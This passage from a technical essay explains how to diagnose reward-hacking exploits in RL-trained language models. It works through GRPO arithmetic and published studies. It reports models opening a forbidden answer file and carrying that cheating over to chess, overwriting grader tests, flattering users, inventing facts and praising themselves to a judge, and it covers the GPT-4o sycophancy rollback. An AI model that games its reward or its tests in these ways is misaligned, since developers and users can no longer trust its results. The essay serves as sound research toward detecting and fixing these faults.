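Osei didn't train an agent without shaping, reasoning that random exploration would be too unlikely to discover either way of raising the count. Osei instead uses the theorem about potential-based shaping to rule out the shaping as a cause, though the 40-step limit slightly weakens this argument.

The trained agent is also weak evidence by itself. It learned on one fixed layout, whereas Osei ran the scripted policies on 20. Some of the reported totals are inconsistent too. The grid has 25 cells, of which four start dirty and one is the bin, so the sensor count begins at 20. The unrepaired agent's final count of 23 is a gain of 3, but the paper gives its gain as 2. The repaired agent gained 3 with two deliveries and nothing covered, so it was still holding one load of dirt at the end, although the paper describes its final policy as free of abandoned dirt.

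None of this changes the diagnosis, which rests on how the sensor assigns credit. We could also settle the question exactly by computing the optimal policy with and without the shaping. On a fixed layout, each of the four patches is dirty, covered or gone, the robot is on one of 25 cells, and it is either carrying dirt or not. That makes at most 3⁴ × 25 × 2 = 4,050 states, or 162,000 counting the 40 time steps, so a computer could do the calculation, including the 40-step limit, in very little time.

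## How does the diagnosis work for language models trained on several rewards?

A language model is also a policy. It writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it may call tools such as a search engine. An episode is one response, or one series of tool calls followed by a final answer. A program or a second model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

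Developers usually score several things at once. The base reward typically checks the outcome, such as whether an answer matches the known one, whether code passes its tests, or how highly a learned judge rates the response. Shaping rewards cover things like the response's format and length, the tools the model called and its intermediate steps. As in driving, the border between the two is unclear. A penalty for long answers is shaping if it only speeds up training, but it is part of the task if users dislike long answers.

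Checking the formula of a shaping term is quick for language models because most of these terms are added once, when the response is complete. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, potential-based shaping adds the same amount to every response to a given prompt. A bonus that varies between responses to the same prompt therefore can't be potential-based, so the theorem by Ng and colleagues doesn't guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

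### What the logs show and what they hide

TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, accepts a list of reward functions with a weight for each. It logs the average and spread of each function under its own name, next to the weighted total. The separate averages are unweighted, so a term with a weight of 0.1 looks ten times larger in its own curve than it is in the total.

Other setups require more work from the developer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes training a search agent with the veRL library. The reward function received only the model's text and the correct answer, so it had to parse the number of searches and the retrieved passages from the text. A parsing error in such a function can look like a change in the model's behaviour. If the function returns one combined score, the developer also has to log its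 parts.

Even a complete log of averages can badly understate a small term's influence, because many of these models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from that response.

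Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the right format earns 0.1, and each group has five responses:

| Group | Rewards | Advantage of the first response | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, nobody earns the format bonus | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| All answers wrong, one has the right format | 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

On a prompt that the model never answers correctly, the format bonus affects training as strongly as a correct answer does on other prompts. Cutting the bonus's weight to 0.01 changes nothing in that group. A developer who sweeps the weight could therefore see the same exploit at every value above zero and wrongly conclude that the bonus isn't responsible. The logged format reward for the group would average 0.02, which looks harmless.

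The advantage can be split by term, in the same way as the return:

advantage = Σ wₖ × (rₖ − average of rₖ in the group) / (standard deviation of the total reward)

Here rₖ is the reward from term k and wₖ is its weight. In the first group, the whole advantage of 2.0 comes from correctness, and in the second it comes from format. Logging how often every response in a group has the same base reward is also useful, since only shaping determines the direction of learning in those groups. In variants of GRPO that leave out the division, the format bonus counts for only a tenth as much as a correct answer.

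### Paying for tool calls

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two long answers is better. The judge can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before it decides. Its base reward is 1 for picking the better answer. The shaping reward gives credit for choosing the right tool, with a weight of 0.5, but only if the final judgment is correct.

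They trained three other versions to see what each part of the reward did:

- With no tool reward, the model searched lazily. It avoided the tools, wrote shorter responses and judged noticeably worse.
- With the weight doubled to 1, average accuracy was 89.6 percent against 86.9 percent for the original weight, which was not a significant difference.
- With tool credit paid even for wrong judgments, the model searched too much, both in training and in testing. Hu and colleagues call this reward hacking.

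The lazy searching is a learning failure. A judge of the same size, trained on the same 27,000 pairs without tools, reached 68 percent on the three test sets, against 91 percent for the finished model with tools. The base reward is accuracy, so it favours searching by a wide margin. But a model that hasn't yet learned to search well gains little from searching and may stop doing it before the benefit appears.

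The over-searching looks like a shaping artifact because it appears when one property of the shaping changes. Such an exploit could raise the expected reward even if it makes the model's judgments less accurate. For a model that judges correctly 90 percent of the time without tools, the table gives the accuracy above which choosing the right tool still earns a higher expected reward.

| Reward for choosing the right tool | Accuracy needed for tool use to earn more |
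|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 0.5, only if the judgment is correct | 60% |
| 1, only if the judgment is correct | 45% |
| 0.5, whatever the judgment | 40% |

With the ungated reward in the last row, a model that picks the right tool and then judges by coin toss earns 1.0 on average, more than the 0.9 for careful judging without tools. Gating the reward on correctness narrows the range of cases where a model gains by giving up accuracy for tool use, but does not eliminate them. With gating and the doubled weight, the coin-tossing model still earns 1.0. The doubled weight did no visible harm, probably because searching makes this judge more accurate, so it seldom has to choose between accuracy and the tool reward.

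Gating, like the cap on the forward bonus in the grid task, changes one property of a reward and keeps the rest. If the exploit disappears under gating, the credit for wrong answers probably sustained it. The evidence has two weaknesses. Hu and colleagues describe and plot the over-searching but don't tabulate how much it reduced accuracy. They also report a range of −0.5 to 1.5 for the ungated reward, which requires a penalty for wrong tools that their stated formula doesn't contain, so the two versions may differ in more than the gate.

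A reward for process steps can also produce a learning failure that looks like a shaping artifact. Suppose a code-repair agent has 20 steps, earns 1 if it stops with all tests passing, and earns 0.03 each time it runs or writes a test. An agent that tests for all 20 steps and never stops earns 0.60. One that makes three edits, runs one test and stops earns 1.03. The best policy makes the edits, tests 16 times and stops on the last step, for 1.48, so it still repairs the code but wastes many steps on testing. An agent that never stops has failed to learn this policy, although the test bonus led it to keep testing.

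### A search agent with five rewards

Verma's search agent has 4 billion parameters and answers factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The base reward is an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Verma added a bonus for answers that the retrieved text supports (grounding) and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

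At first, Verma added the five terms together. Around step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, and 88 percent of answers passed the grounding measure, but the rate of exact answers had fallen to 19.9 percent. Around step 1,302 the responses grew too long and training collapsed. Doubling the permitted length only delayed a second collapse until step 1,416.

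Verma blames the summing of rewards, which lets a wrong answer still earn points for grounding. That is plausible, but another explanation also fits the numbers. The base reward is an F1 score, which gives partial credit, while the task metric requires an exact match. If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris France", the F1 score is 0.67 and the exact-match score is 0. A model that pads its answers can therefore gain base reward while its exact-match score falls, which would be a flaw in the base reward. The average F1 scores at steps 500 and 1,000 would distinguish the two explanations, which the total training reward can't do.

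The later ablations also complicate the story. Verma's repair multiplies the four shaping terms by a gate that depends on the F1 score:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (shaping terms)

σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0.5 at an F1 of 0 to 0.73 at an F1 of 1. The gate is closed when the answer is completely wrong and 0.73 when it is completely right. When Verma took the gate out but kept a separate technique for stabilising training, the agent did worse but didn't collapse. The sum therefore seems to explain some of the lost accuracy, while the collapse needed something else as well.

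When an answer is wrong, the gate removes the search penalties along with the grounding bonus, however many searches the model made. Unlimited searching therefore goes unpenalized again on questions the model can't answer. Penalties still reduce the reward for correct answers, and if they exceed the grounding bonus by more than 1.37, a perfect answer scores below a completely wrong one. A developer who wants to limit searching on every question could apply the gate to the bonuses but not to the penalties.

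Gating needs some correct answers. Verma warns that when nearly every answer scores zero, the gate shuts off all the shaping and the model has nothing to learn from. In that case, an exploit may disappear under the gate because the model stopped learning.

#### When the answer score alone goes wrong

Verma also trained the agent on the F1 score alone. It began to make many redundant searches, its answers didn't improve, and training collapsed. Verma stopped the run at about step 600. Removing every shaping term made the behaviour worse, which at first sight suggests a flaw in the base reward.

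The excessive searching and the collapse have different causes, and comparing returns distinguishes them. The F1 score depends only on the final answer, so an agent that searches ten times earns the same as one that searches twice if they give the same answer. Verma adds that extra searches occasionally help and rarely hurt, so the score may slightly favour them. If the agent is supposed to search economically, the base reward omits part of the task and the excessive searching is a base flaw; otherwise, it is only an inefficient habit.

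The collapse is almost certainly a learning failure. An agent that answers worse can't get a higher F1 score, so if the model at step 600 scored lower than an earlier version, training had moved away from a better policy it had already found. Scoring saved responses from both versions would confirm this in minutes. Verma argues that a single reward gives training only one direction to follow, so learning stalls when that direction is exhausted, while several rewards are rarely exhausted at the same time. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but one stopped run isn't enough to establish it.

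The experiment also does not show which shaping term had prevented the trouble, because it removed all four at once. Verma began removing them one at a time, but the run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, the run without the search penalty stopped at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started. The search penalty is the obvious candidate, but this has not been confirmed.

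Some of the agent's worst failures came from a limit on the number of turns, not from its rewards. The agent did badly on questions that need several searches, and raising the limit to four turns added about 15 percentage points. Rewording the search tool's description, without any training, added about one point on average. Limits and instructions are much easier to change than a reward, so it makes sense to check them first.

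### Flaws in the correctness check

The cleanest example of a base flaw comes from Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives an interval that contains the target, and a separate file contains the target itself. The instructions tell the model not to open that file. A correct solution on attempt n earns

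0.8 + 0.2/n,

and failure earns 0.

Before training, the model opened the forbidden file in about 15 percent of attempts. Within ten updates it did so every time, and the rate of honest solutions fell to zero. The figures are averages over three runs.

No term in the reward refers to the file. A model that looks up the target and solves the puzzle at once earns 1, the maximum. An honest model can also earn 1 once it discovers that the target is always the lowest number in the interval. Until then it earns 0.9 for a solution on the second attempt, 0.85 on the fourth, and nothing if it fails. Even without the small bonus for speed, which might look like a shaping term to blame, an honest model could at best tie with one that cheats.

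Fel and colleagues then found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to opening the forbidden file, and penalized the model by subtracting a score along that direction from the reward. The model stopped opening the file and learned to solve 96 to 98 percent of the puzzles honestly. As a control, they subtracted a score along a random direction instead, and the model cheated exactly as before, so the first penalty probably didn't stop the cheating just by disturbing training.

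These honest models also serve as reference policies. An honest model with a 98 percent success rate earns at most 0.98, while a model that opens the file and solves the puzzle earns up to 1. The unmodified reward therefore doesn't favor honesty, even for a model that has mastered the game.

The penalty also avoids the problem of small terms taking over in GRPO. Its weight shrinks in proportion to the spread of task rewards within the group, so the penalty vanishes when all the responses earn the same task reward. But it also vanishes if every response cheats and succeeds, so it has to take effect while some responses still don't cheat. This was possible here because the model cheated only 15 percent of the time at the start.

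Coding tasks have a similar weakness. If a grader defines its test function and then runs the model's code in the same program, that code can replace the tests by defining another function with the same name. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) provides a coding environment in which a 4-billion-parameter model learns to do this. To confirm that the flaw is in the task reward, a developer can run the saved answers against a clean copy of the tests in a separate program. If an answer passed during training but fails there, the fault is in the grader.

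The same work includes a medical chat environment, where the model exploits the reward by agreeing with the user, and a biography environment, where it makes facts up. Neither environment has a clean copy of a test suite to check against, so confirming the flaw requires a doctor, a fact-checker or at least a different grader.

#### Faults learned in another task

A fault in one task's reward can lead a model to cheat on a different task. Fel and colleagues tested their Countdown models on chess puzzles without training them on chess, again with the solution in a forbidden file. The original model opened the file in 30 percent of episodes and solved 26 percent of the puzzles honestly. The model that had learned to cheat at Countdown opened the file in 99 percent of episodes and solved 1 percent of the puzzles honestly.

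The model had learned to cheat from a reward for a different game, so an engineer who saw only the chess results might examine the chess reward, find nothing wrong and suspect a learning failure. Developers often train one language model on many tasks, so the search for a faulty reward has to include every training task. Continuing to train the model on chess alone would show whether the chess reward sustains the cheating, but not where the cheating began.

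### When the base reward is one learned score

A learned judge or reward model gives a whole response a single score. If it scores confident or flattering answers higher, that bias is mixed into the same number as its estimate of quality. The log has one curve, which rises whether the answers improve or the model learns to flatter the judge.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment called CHERRL, built to show what separate reward curves would reveal. One judge scores each response against a written list of criteria. A second judge looks for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 if it is present. The model trains on the sum, so it gains from praising itself whenever this lowers the first judge's score by less than 0.5. The log records the two scores separately. The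 exploit comes from a deliberate flaw in the shaping term, unlike Osei's covered dirt, where the deliberate flaw was in the base reward.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tried four features on two sets of tasks, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. Typically, the total reward kept rising while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. They also used the separate logs to date the start of the exploit, which they defined as the first step at which the gap between the two curves and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had each passed a threshold. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common step and the range.

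The exploit began early when the bonus rewarded a certain tone or choice of words, and later when it rewarded self-praise. They argue that the model more easily finds a feature that already correlates with good answers. They suspect that in the two combinations without an exploit, the rewarded feature was too rare for the model to come across in time. A fault in the reward may therefore stay hidden for much of a training run, so a clean log from the first few hundred steps doesn't rule one out.

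The diagnosis works in CHERRL because its builders know what they added to the reward and can track a "clean" score without it. Ordinary training has no such score. A second judge can approximate it, but both judges in CHERRL run on the same underlying model, so any bias they share would also affect the "clean" score. An independent judge or a sample of human ratings is a better check.

#### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

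OpenAI described such a fault in May 2025. An update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

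The explanation is credible because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The update contained several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI described no training run that left out only the user ratings. The diagnosis also depends on which reward counts as the task reward. If the main signal defines the task, the ratings are an addition that distorted it. But if the task is to please users, the ratings measure it directly, and the fault lies in the task reward.

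#### Splitting a learned reward into features

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the separate parts after training has finished, without access to the original reward. They compare the responses of a model before and after training. If training raised the probability of a response a great deal, the reward must have favoured it:

reward / β = log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for the prompt

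β is a number that says how strongly training held the model to its starting point. In practice they don't compute the probabilities. They train a network to pick out the one response from the trained model among four from the original, and use its score as the reconstructed reward.

A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then splits the score into a sum of contributions from many features, only a few of which are active for any one response. To find the suspicious features, the method looks for those that contribute at least two standard deviations more than usual in a set of known exploits. On a model that had learned to write overly long responses, it picked out 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

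When Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction against five known reward models, the rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89. (They claim at least 0.89 throughout in their introduction.) Given one exploit and one normal response, the suspicious features scored the exploit higher 86 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 68 to 72 percent for the original reward.

Inferring a reward from the model's behaviour helps describe an exploit, but it doesn't show where the exploit came from, because the method infers a reward even for behaviour that no actual reward favoured. Suppose a training failure raises the probability of a rambling answer from 1 to 20 percent. The formula gives that answer a reconstructed reward log 20, or about 3, higher than that of an answer whose probability stayed the same, although its actual reward may have been lower. The method therefore can't distinguish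 a learning failure from a fault in the reward.

The method from Beigi and colleagues also can't divide its result between the base reward and the shaping. A feature for length, for example, could come from the judge or from a separate length bonus. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same model, and that their method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled exploits, so somebody must already know what the exploit looks like. A developer who still has the reward model can avoid part of this problem by splitting that model's score into features.

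### Which of the earlier tests still work

The exact solution doesn't carry over to language models. A 500-token response from a vocabulary of 150,000 can take about 10²⁵⁸⁸ forms, too many for value iteration to find the best one.

Rescoring carries over well to language models because their responses are text, which is easy to store with the prompt and the tool results. The developer can then rescore a response with a different judge or a repaired test suite. References are also often easier to find than in robotics, because the developer can use answers from humans, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model.

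The diagnosis should compare responses to the same prompt, because those are the only ones GRPO compares. If a model cheats on hard prompts and answers honestly on easy ones, the honest responses may have the higher average reward even though cheating gets a higher reward than answering honestly on every hard prompt.

The task metric must be measured on enough questions. Verma at first chose between versions of the search agent using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. One version's score on a trivia dataset fell from 66.7 to 55.6 percent when he used 500 questions. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of the same version gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall he attributes to reward hacking, so a fall of that size is meaningful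 only if both scores come from the same evaluation.

Ablation works in principle, with the same confounds as for other agents, but the compute it requires limits its use. According to Verma, a published run at the frontier of this kind of training trains a model with 32 billion parameters on dozens of graphics cards for two weeks. Removing each of five reward terms in turn, with five seeds for each version and five for the full reward, takes 30 runs. At two weeks each, that is more than a year on one such cluster. Almost nobody will do this, so most published attributions for language models rest on one to three runs of a small model.

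A design that takes less compute starts two training runs from a version of the model saved shortly before the exploit began, one with the suspect term and one without it. This requires a log that shows when the exploit began, which is another reason to record each term separately. In Countdown, cheating took over within ten updates, so five pairs of runs would need about 100 updates. A slow decline like the search agent's would need hundreds of steps per run.

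In Countdown, the developer could use the same saved versions to continue training both the cheating model and an honest one on the plain task reward. An honest model that solves 98 percent of puzzles might stay honest for a long time, because it hardly ever opens the file and so has few cheating responses to learn from. That would show only that the model doesn't rediscover the exploit, since cheating still earns at least as much reward as solving the puzzles honestly. Mixing some cheating responses into the honest model's training would make the test fairer.
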